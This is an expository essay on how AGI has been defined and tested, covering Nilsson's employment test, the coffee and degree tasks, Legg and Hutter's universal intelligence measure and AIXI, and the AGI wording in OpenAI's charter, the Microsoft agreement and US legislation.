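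Nilsson's test includes physical work. His slides give a sample of 22 jobs from a list of more than 1,500, and at least eight are mainly physical, including roofer's helper, small engine repairer and hand packer. A program without a body could therefore score at most 14 out of 22, or 64%, on this sample. The maximum would be lower if testers also excluded the jobs of security guard, tour guide and shop assistant, which have to be done in person. On this point Nilsson is much stricter than Morris and colleagues, who do not require physical skill for AGI.

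A more serious problem is that many narrow programs together might pass. A company could in principle write 1,500 programs for 1,500 jobs and score 100%, even if no single program could do two of them. Nilsson's slides raised a similar question. They listed game playing, speech recognition, expert judgment and other achievements, then asked whether some combination of these skills would add up to human-level AI, and left the answer open. His preference for an educable system does not settle the question, because it is advice on how to pass the test and not one of its rules. In 1995 he had expected general programs to use specialized ones as tools, much as people do, which suggests that he would have accepted a large collection of narrow programs if a general program was in charge of it.

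Testers could rule out a fixed collection of programs, however large, by keeping some jobs off the published list and measuring how long a system takes to learn one of them from the training a new employee receives.

Nilsson's employment test required machines to do most of the work people do for pay, but popular summaries often omit this breadth. A 2024 copy of Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* describes the test as requiring a machine to do *an* economically important job at least as well as people do it, a standard that automatic telephone exchanges met many decades ago.

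### Coffee and a degree

Testing a machine in 1,500 jobs is hard, so other researchers of the period proposed single tasks that seemed to need general ability. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in a 2007 interview that he doubted a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned his remark into a test. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home, where it must knock or ring and explain itself. The householder has agreed to the experiment but has no special knowledge of robots. The robot must then find the kitchen and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

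The test is difficult partly because the robot has to discover the problems as well as solve them. It may have knocked on the wrong door. A gesture may be the only clue to which cupboard holds the coffee. The top of the pot may be missing, which matters with a percolator but not with a drip pot. Adams and colleagues estimate that a ten-year-old who had practised for a week in a variety of homes could manage in the vast majority of others. They also think cheating would be extremely difficult, because the only economical way to prepare a robot is to make it good at learning household chores in general. They describe coffee-making as a special case of the employment test.

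Foresight Institute's *AI* doubts that any robot of the period could come close to passing, and names Mahru-Z and Willow Garage's PR2 as examples. But a pass would be weaker evidence of general intelligence than Adams and colleagues imply. Their argument against cheating is about cost, but a company with enough money could train a robot on thousands of kitchens. That robot would be very good in kitchens but might still be unable to do unrelated tasks, such as filling in a tax return.

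Goertzel proposed a broader task in 2012. He would accept a robot as an AGI when it could enrol at a university, take classes as people do and get its degree. MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, thinks this is probably harder than making coffee but easier than the employment test. According to the Wikipedia article, language models can now pass degree-level exams without attending the classes. That does not meet Goertzel's condition, because a chemistry student starts with little chemistry and learns it over several years, while a language model has already been trained on the textbooks before the first lecture. A fair version would need a subject absent from the training data. The test also favours academic ability, and many generally intelligent people have no degree.

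### The competency list of 2012

The paper by Adams and colleagues grew out of a workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2009. Adams, Goertzel and their ten co-authors disagreed about how to define general intelligence, but they adopted Nilsson's employment standard as a practical goal. They placed it at the far corner of a map whose axes came from two theories of child development. Jean Piaget's theory describes the stages a child's own thinking passes through, and Lev Vygotsky's describes how children learn from other people and from their culture. The group placed coffee-making, preschool, school and unfamiliar video games on the map as milestones toward the employment standard.

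They also listed 14 competency areas: perception, memory, attention, social interaction, planning, motivation, actuation (physical skills), reasoning, communication, learning, modelling oneself and others, emotion, building and creation, and quantitative skill. Each area had several parts. Memory, for instance, included working memory and memory for events. The list was meant to stop researchers from choosing only tasks that suited their own test environment.

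Each area was supposed to generate scored tasks. In one task for the "self and other" area, the system watches Ben put a red ball in a red box in front of Sam. Sam leaves the room, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, the system must say where Sam thinks the ball is. To answer "the red box", it must keep Sam's beliefs separate from its own.

Adams and colleagues saw the same danger as in the employment test, and called it the "big switch statement", in which programmers write a narrow program for each task and a simple selector to choose among them. Their main defence was to include tasks that require learning and generalization, and to prefer broad families of tasks to specific ones. They did not rule out that human intelligence works like a big switch statement, but they didn't want to encourage researchers to build one.

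Like the 2025 definition, the 2012 list divides general intelligence into areas to be tested separately. Hendrycks and colleagues took their areas from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists derived from test scores. Adams and colleagues chose theirs through discussion and called their method intuitive. Their list was also broader, including smell, empathy and physical skill. They thought the list was probably neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence.

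They suggested a rough way to measure progress. A system that performs well on tasks from 25% of the areas, in several of the scenarios, would justify a claim of interesting progress. At 50%, or seven of the 14 areas, the progress would be very substantial, and at 90%, or 13 areas, its creators could say they were almost there. But a system that performs well in 13 areas could still be unable to learn, which would leave it far from the educable machine Nilsson wanted.

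Adams and colleagues also considered a mathematical definition, the formula for universal intelligence that Legg and Hutter had published in 2007, but they doubted that it could replace their list. Even if researchers agreed on a formula for general intelligence, they would still not know what counts as human-level, because people perform well mainly in the kinds of environment in which human minds develop, and nobody had worked out how to describe those environments formally.

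## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, 2007

Before they published their formula, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected 71 definitions of intelligence, including one of their own, in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Of these, 18 came from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The definitions differ a good deal. The psychologist Lewis Terman called intelligence "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", while Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer, called it "the ability to solve hard problems". Another psychologist, Edwin Boring, said it was whatever intelligence tests measure.

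Legg and Hutter noticed that many of the definitions described an individual agent interacting with its surroundings, concerned its success at some goal, and required it to adapt to different goals and surroundings. Legg and Hutter combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

The sentence does not fit every entry. Terman's definition mentions no goal, and Legg and Hutter (2007) dismiss it in *Universal Intelligence* because it only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. Several AI researchers, including Ray Kurzweil and Pei Wang, wanted an intelligent system to manage with limited resources, a requirement Legg and Hutter deliberately left out. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain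 was smaller. They do give credit for learning quickly from little data, since a fast learner starts succeeding sooner, but François Chollet later made learning efficiency the centre of his definition.

The sentence also mentions no mental abilities. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of abilities such as memory and planning, and they allow that a machine might achieve the same effect through abilities people do not have. Adams and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2012, listing 14 areas of competence.

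### Agent, environment and reward

Legg and Hutter turned the sentence into mathematics using the framework of reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent can be anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, including a person pressing buttons.

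One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the agent guesses how many heads will come up and wins both coins if it is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

Legg and Hutter used rewards because they could not assume that every agent understands instructions. People train dogs with treats for the same reason. The environment's rule for giving rewards determines the agent's goal, so a tester can set any task by choosing a suitable environment.

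An agent's success in an environment is its expected total reward, V. This raises the question of how to compare reward now with reward later. A common answer is to multiply rewards by some factor, such as 0.95, for every step into the future. But an agent that uses 0.95 hardly plans beyond about 20 steps, and whatever the limit, some task will need a longer view. Legg and Hutter instead admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1:

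V(π, μ) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Here π is the agent, μ is the environment and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards. Legg and Hutter took the "wide range of environments" to be every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate, including those with random events. Critics objected that the real universe might not be computable. Legg and Hutter replied that no known law of physics is uncomputable in the relevant sense, and that a computable approximation would in any case be extremely accurate.

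### Kolmogorov complexity and the weights

An agent has a separate V for each of infinitely many environments, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single number. They could not weight the environments equally, because a finite total cannot be split equally among infinitely many things. They gave simpler environments more weight.

Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K. The K of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. The record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a trillion, since no program much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. The K of an environment is the length of the shortest program that specifies how it behaves. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, because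 a bit has two possible values. Universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all the environments μ

The main argument for these weights is Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but few people would call that the intelligent answer. Legg and Hutter wanted agents to do better on average if they prefer simple explanations.

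Legg and Hutter had to say "on average" because good reasoning can lead to a bad result in a particular environment. In another of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, but this time the man shoots those who do. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

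An environment's complexity, K, is different from its difficulty. An environment with elaborate, unpredictable observations has a high K, but if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does, even an agent that does nothing will get the maximum score.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This is a fair objection to the exact rate at which the weights fall, but any weights with a finite total must still tilt toward simplicity. Only finitely many environments have a K below any given number, so such weights must leave almost nothing for environments beyond some level of complexity.

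### AIXI and some simpler agents

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. AIXI treats every computable environment as a candidate for the one it is in and gives each an initial weight of 2^(−K). After each observation, it lowers the weight of candidates in which that observation was unlikely. It then considers the possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward over all the candidates.

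No agent can have a higher Υ than AIXI, because AIXI maximizes the same weighted sum. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter constructed for his theory of AIXI, so AIXI's top rank is not independent evidence for the measure. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K. Even if a program could, calculating all those futures would take far too long.

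Legg and Hutter also compared much simpler agents. An agent that acts at random usually scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, does very well at chess but fails in nearly all other environments. Chess is a rather complex environment, so it has a small weight. Deep Blue therefore scores below a basic learning program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and follows the table 90% of the time.

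A program that remembers two steps back scores higher than the basic program, and one that also plans two steps ahead scores higher still. Legg and Hutter illustrate the value of planning with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward and climbing earns none, but sliding down earns 16 times as much as resting would in the same step. A program that considers only the next reward will climb only by accident.

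### A toy case

A made-up example with two environments, a button game and a maze, shows how the sum works. On Machine 1, the button game has a K of 2 bits and the maze a K of 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.5 in the button game and 1.0 in the maze, while Agent B earns 0.9 and 0. On Machine 2, the two K values are swapped.

| Reference machine | Weight of button game | Weight of maze | Agent A | Agent B |
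|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.5/4 + 1.0/32 = 0.156 | 0.9/4 + 0/32 = 0.225 |
| Machine 2 | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.5/32 + 1.0/4 = 0.266 | 0.9/32 + 0/4 = 0.028 |

On Machine 1, B is the more intelligent agent, although it cannot do the maze at all. On Machine 2, A scores more than nine times as much as B. The agents, the environments and the rewards are the same in both rows.

The K values can differ because a reference machine is rather like a programming language, and some things are shorter to write in one language than in another. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the example of Lisp, a language designed around lists. A reference machine resembling Lisp would give more weight to environments that can be described compactly using lists, while one resembling Prolog, a language of logical rules, would give more weight to environments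 with a logical structure.

### How much the reference machine matters

Mathematicians who work with K usually regard the choice of machine as harmless, because any universal machine can simulate any other if it first reads a translation program. Switching machines therefore changes K by at most the length of that program, whatever the string. If a string has a K of a trillion bits, an extra 100 bits make no practical difference.

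Differences in K can have a very large effect on Υ, because K is in the exponent. A difference of 3 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2³ = 8, which was enough to reverse the ranking of A and B. A difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Environments with higher K can't be relied on to outweigh this effect, because most of the weight lies on those with low K, where the choice of machine matters most. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a K above 100, but that an agent's results in the environments at or below 100 almost completely determine its score.

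Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents. They suggested limiting the choice to simple machines, and expected that switching between these would have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents. They also mentioned Markus Müller's attempt to identify the simplest machines mathematically, which had not yet produced a satisfactory answer.

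Hutter himself later helped to show how serious the problem was. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) start with any computable policy, such as always pressing the same button. They construct a reference machine whose most heavily weighted environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent does anything else. They call this outcome hell. An AIXI that uses this machine will follow the policy as long as it expects the policy to yield more than some tiny amount of reward. Because it never tries anything else, it never gets evidence that doing so wouldn't lead to hell.

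Such an AIXI can perform very badly by ordinary standards. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will also be right a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter prove that for any version of the measure, some AIXI built on another machine scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also prove that any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum when the measure is based on a suitable machine.

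The reversal in the toy case can be made extreme. Suppose an environment gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and the full reward otherwise. Leike and Hutter show that some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter constructed these machines to cause problems and describe them as unnatural. Their proofs therefore show that the formula alone does not rule out absurd rankings, but not that an ordinary choice of machine produces them. Nobody has found a good way to exclude the bad machines. Müller looked for a stable set of probabilities based on how easily machines imitate one another, but no such set exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translation programs to and from some standard machine,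 but then somebody has to choose the standard. This requirement is also a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because by Leike and Hutter's bound, if the tiny amount in the hell example is 0.001, the bad machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run the programs of a normal one.

Later work solves some of these problems. AIXI explores too little, so it never corrects a bad starting assumption. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores more, and in every computable environment its performance approaches the best possible on average over time, whatever the reference machine. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is the right standard. To meet it, BayesExp has to try actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and an agent can also meet it by falling into a trap where nothing it does matters any more. BayesExp also doesn't change Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, which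 still needs weights from some reference machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* proposes comparing agents with each other instead of giving each a score, but concedes that Legg and Hutter's measure is easier to compute with.

Legg and Veness discuss a more practical solution, a complex reference machine that resembles the real world. If the machine had three-dimensional space and physics built in, an agent would face each kind of problem about as often as it would in life, and the rankings would probably be more useful. But someone would have to decide which features to build in, and Legg and Hutter had wanted a measure that did not depend on human judgments about which problems are important.

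### Uncomputable complexity

In the toy case, a K of 5 for the maze means that no program shorter than five bits produces it. To check this, a tester would have to run every shorter program, but some programs never stop, and no general method can always tell these from slow ones. A tester who finds a program that produces the maze knows that K is at most that program's length, but in general cannot prove that no shorter one exists.

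Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, a property nobody can verify, and then check real sequences for a long list of particular regularities. If passing those checks were the definition, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all and so counted as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should keep the strong definition and improve the tests. This is a good defence of an uncomputable definition, but researchers must still choose an approximation before they can use the formula to settle a dispute about any particular machine.

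They suggested replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time, such as Leonid Levin's Kt complexity or Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior. A very short program that runs for a billion years would then no longer count as simple, which fits common sense better. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) also recommends the Speed Prior and notes that testers can apply the formula to a smaller set of environments.

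### Whether reward captures intelligence

Legg and Hutter accept the criticism that people do not receive a numerical reward from their environment after each action. Pain and pleasure arise inside the body, so a more accurate model would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that interprets events and issues the rewards. They kept rewards in the environment for simplicity. They could not let the agent control its own rewards, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

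A harder case for the definition is an agent that tries to earn as little reward as possible. Leike and Hutter observe that this is as difficult as earning as much as possible, since swapping high and low rewards turns one task into the other. But a version of AIXI that minimizes reward has the lowest score of any agent. A chess master who loses every game on purpose would also score low, because Υ measures ability only in agents that pursue the reward the tester has chosen. Legg and Hutter argue that if an agent pursues no goal, its intelligence is unobservable and has no practical consequences. This does not quite answer the case of the minimizer, because anyone could discover its skill by reversing the rewards.

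Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up its replies in a giant list, also scores well. Leike and Hutter prove that an agent can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for enough steps in a table. Legg and Hutter had already accepted this kind of result, since they did not care whether an agent was clever or "absurdly inefficient" inside, provided that it could solve a huge range of problems. They likewise replied to Searle that Υ already partly measures understanding if it affects what an agent can do, and that understanding is of no practical concern if it has no effect.

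Another criticism relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method does better than any other on average when all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter point out that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because it weights problems unequally.

### Two attempts at a usable test

José Hernández-Orallo had used similar ideas in the 1990s to build the C-Test. It asks people or machines to continue letter sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and rates each sequence's complexity using Levin's Kt. Legg and Hutter thought his was the only formal definition of intelligence that had so far produced a usable test. Their main criticism was that test-takers only have to spot patterns and never have to act.

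*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) presented an interactive successor, the anytime test. It was meant to work for any person, animal or machine, however slow or fast, clever or dull. A tester should also be able to stop it at any moment and get an estimate of the score, with more time giving a better estimate.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe restricted the environments so that a small number of short trials could give a reliable result. Each environment must react immediately to what the agent does, discriminate between agents, and be balanced, so that its rewards don't favour high or low scores from the start. They also gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter had. The test adjusts its difficulty to the agent as it runs, to avoid wasting time on environments that are far too easy or too hard. These changes make the test much more practical,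 but it is no longer a direct estimate of Υ. In 2026 the AGI Society still included the test among the main proposed tests of general intelligence, while noting that researchers have not generally accepted any of them.

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the formula. They avoided calculating K by generating programs at random, one bit at a time. The chance of generating a particular program of n bits is 2^(−n), so short programs come up more often without any further weighting. Each program defines an environment, and the agent's score is its average reward over the sample:

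estimated score = (total reward in program 1 + … + total reward in program N) / N

They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for producing random values. The test discards any program that runs for more than 1,000 computing steps in a single turn, which excludes programs that never stop. It also runs each environment a second time with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

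Legg and Veness tested six agents, five of them on 10,000 sampled programs each. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked as they had expected. The random agent scored lowest, and Freq, which only tracks the average reward for each action, scored second lowest. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation, ranked above Freq. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest, and its score rose when Legg and Veness let it search further before acting. It lost its lead in shorter trials because it learned more slowly than the simpler agents. Which of two agents is rated more intelligent may therefore depend on how long the trial lasts.

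The experiment provides some evidence that a natural reference machine gives sensible results. The ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape, the order of reward and observation, or the computing limit. But these were small changes to one machine, and they describe their result as a single data point, though they found it encouraging that BF was the first machine they tried. The agents were also fairly similar reinforcement learners, so the experiment does not show how the test would rank very different systems.

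### No human threshold

An IQ score compares a person with other people. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale, because a machine's rank among other machines would change whenever somebody built better ones. As a result, no point on the scale corresponds to human ability. In the toy case, scores of 0.156 and 0.225 don't show whether either agent is as intelligent as a person, and the same is true with infinitely many environments. Υ measures general intelligence, but a definition of AGI would also need a minimum score.

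Legg and Hutter expected that people, if tested, would do well in very simple environments. They were unsure about complex ones, because much of the brain is specialized for processing information from the human senses. They wondered whether people would score much higher than some existing learning programs.

A 2011 experiment suggests that the worry was justified. Legg and Veness report that Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, gave people and a simple Q-learning program the same interactive test. Each environment had three, six or nine randomly connected states, and the rewards and punishments moved along a fixed random path. The people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect this was because random patterns suit algorithms better than people, who might well have won in environments with more familiar structure. The result supports Adams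 and colleagues' doubt that the formula can show what counts as human-level. If the average human score in that experiment had been the threshold for AGI, a program that does little more than update a table of numbers would have passed.

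## Definitions in company charters, contracts and law, 2018 to 2026

A contract whose terms change when AGI arrives must specify when a machine counts as AGI, which Legg and Hutter's scale does not do. Since 2018, AI companies have put the term into charters and commercial agreements, and American legislators have begun to put it into bills. The drafters of these documents mostly wanted to settle who gets paid, who may use a technology, or what a government should prepare for. Their definitions are short, and the choice of a single word can have large consequences.

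### The wording of OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its principles published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition resembles Nilsson's employment test but is stricter, because it requires machines to do the work better than people, not just acceptably.

"Highly autonomous" rules out a machine that needs a person working with it. A program that drafts a clause whenever a lawyer asks for one isn't doing the lawyer's job on its own. But the Charter sets no minimum time that a system must work unaided. A system might handle a customer's complaint without help and still be unable to run a complaints department for a month. Because the Charter uses the plural "systems", a large collection of narrow programs could qualify, as it could under Nilsson's test.

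"Outperform humans" does not specify which humans, or at what. A translation program may be far faster and cheaper than a professional translator but make a few more mistakes. A hotel would probably prefer it for menus, but a court would not want it for witness statements.

The phrase "most economically valuable work" is the hardest to apply. It could even refer to the work that is most valuable, such as surgery, though readers generally take it to mean more than half of all work with economic value. As with Nilsson's test, the result then depends on the unit. Suppose a town pays for 100 hours of work a week, 70 of them home care at $15 an hour and 30 legal work at $100 an hour. Machines outperform the lawyers but not the carers:

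share of hours = 30 / 100 = 30%

share of wages = (30 × 100) / (30 × 100 + 70 × 15) = 3,000 / 4,050 = 74%

Machines outperform people at most of the town's work when it is measured by wages, but at less than a third when it is measured by hours. Neither figure includes unpaid care for one's own parents. Wages can also fall once machines do the work. If competition cut the price of legal work to $1 an hour, the machines' share of the total would drop from 74% to 3%, even though they would be doing the same work. An assessor would therefore have to use prices from before automation.

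OpenAI's descriptions of AGI have varied. The Charter's definition does not exclude physical work, so it covers roofing and nursing as well as accounting. Fortune (2025) attributes to the company a less demanding public definition, a system that performs most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. This version leaves out physical work, and the system only has to match humans. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work or autonomy. A machine that could solve any intellectual problem but acted only when asked might meet this description and fail the Charter's.

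The Charter does not specify who decides whether a system is AGI, although one of its promises depends on the definition. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. To keep this promise, the company would have to forecast a rival's progress toward a standard that is hard to apply even to a finished machine. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that cover present-day issues as well as a future AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). OpenAI still expects periods in which it will need to work with "other AGI efforts" on safety problems before going further.

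### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. "All" is much stricter than "most", and for Hassabis it includes the inventiveness of the best scientists. He has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A machine could outperform people at nearly every paid job and still fail this test, because almost no jobs require discoveries of that kind. His colleagues' 2023 paper on levels of AGI sets a lower standard, since its "Competent" level requires only the performance of a median skilled adult.

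In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called AGI an imprecise term burdened with science fiction and hype, and wrote about "powerful AI" instead. He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and mathematics, can use a computer as a remote employee does, and can work by itself on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

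This description is more precise than the Charter's about which humans the system is compared with and how long it can work unsupervised. It also combines what a system can do with how much hardware its owner has, which other definitions keep separate. A company with one slow copy of a machine as able as a Nobel laureate would not yet have everything on Amodei's list, though the machine would be just as intelligent. Amodei wanted to estimate how quickly AI might speed up medicine and economic growth, and for that purpose the number of copies is as important as the quality of each.

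### The Microsoft agreement

Microsoft, which has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, became its preferred commercial partner in July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) traces the wording from that announcement onward in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under the original arrangement, the arrival of AGI would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had arrived, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it prematurely.

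In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete standard in 2023. According to Willison's account of the report, they would count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had built systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The figure came from documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and the agreement itself was not public. OpenAI then had a "capped-profit" structure, which limited how much investors could earn, so the threshold was based on the terms of the investment and not on a measurement of a machine's abilities.

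When the companies revised the agreement in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI had a reason to declare early, because verification would end its revenue share payments. The panel protected Microsoft against a false declaration, but less against a late one, since the announcement describes no way for Microsoft or the panel to act before OpenAI does. The announcement does not list the panel's members or criteria, so it is unclear whether the $100 billion threshold still applied. A joint statement of February 2026, quoted by Willison, confirmed only that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

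The October terms also gave Microsoft the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, the models would be subject to limits on computing power, set well above what developers used to train the leading models of the time. Computing power is a poor measure of intelligence, but two companies can agree on how much of it a model has used.

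On 27 April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. The table compares the two announcements, the later one from Microsoft (2026).

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that AGI exists | OpenAI declares it, and an expert panel verifies the declaration | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
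| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap |

If the panel had verified AGI in June 2027 under the October terms, Microsoft would have kept its licence to the models but lost its exclusive rights, its access to research methods and its future revenue share. Under the April terms, Microsoft has already lost its exclusive rights, but its revenue share continues until 2030 regardless of what the models can do.

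Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and The Decoder reports the same. This is clearly right about the revenue share and the licence to models. For the main terms, the companies replaced AGI with calendar dates, so they no longer had to define it. The announcement doesn't mention research methods, which leaves a small chance that the earlier rule on those survived the amendment.

### Profit and intelligence

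A profit threshold does not measure intelligence. Apple's iPhone has earned far more than $100 billion but is not AGI. The Charter's definition excludes the iPhone, which does not work autonomously or outperform people at any job. The reported contract standard did not require the profitable systems to be general, so OpenAI could in principle have met it with a narrow program that designed one extremely successful drug.

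The threshold can also exclude machines that are general. If three companies build equally capable general machines and compete on price, customers may get nearly all the benefit while the companies earn little. A machine that its makers gave away would earn them nothing. The reported wording partly avoids this problem because it refers to what systems are *able* to earn. But accountants can audit only past profits. Estimating what a system could earn requires a forecast, and the two companies in the agreement would have had opposite interests in the result.

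The threshold can be defended as a commercial term that the lawyers never meant as a description of a mind. Microsoft had taken a financial risk in return for a limited reward, and the threshold kept Microsoft's rights from lapsing before OpenAI could pay that reward. It makes sense for that purpose, and the parties could have used it without mentioning AGI.

Whether an economic standard suits public policy depends on the policy. A government planning unemployment insurance needs to know how many people machines are replacing, not whether the machines understand anything. A safety regulator needs to know what a system could do before anyone deploys it. A regulator using an economic threshold could identify a dangerous system too late, because firms can take years to adopt a technology that already works, and a system capable of a serious cyberattack could cause great harm before it made any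 money.

### Statutes and bills

In July 2025, U.S. Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604*, a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the Department of Defense. It defined AGI as AI systems with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", and distinguished them from narrow systems designed for specific tasks. The definition specifies breadth but not which humans the systems should be compared with. "Potential" is also loose, since it could cover a system that might reach human level after further training.

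Congress included a very similar committee in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text. Congress dropped AGI from the committee's name and removed the definition of the term, though the section does define "innovation ecosystem". AGI remains in the committee's duties, which include preparing a policy for systems more advanced than any existing ones, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", studying technologies that could lead to AGI, and assessing whether adversaries are pursuing it.

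This omission probably does little harm, because the committee studies and plans, and no one will be fined or lose a licence if its members disagree about whether a particular model counts as AGI. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the banned systems as those that exceed human cognitive ability, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A summary of the bill, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, is broader and covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains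 or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.

The summary's wording is "match or exceed" rather than "exceed", so a machine that only equals people across many tasks would count as superintelligent. Most researchers would call that machine AGI at most. A developer would also need to know which people the machine has to match and how many domains count as a broad range. The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described it.

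On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order applies to the executive branch's own documents and changes no statute. For now, "super intelligence" has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing law, so its official use does not imply superhuman ability. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describe artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which is probably broad enough to include a spam filter. The order also asks the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition by late November 2026, but only Congress could enact it.

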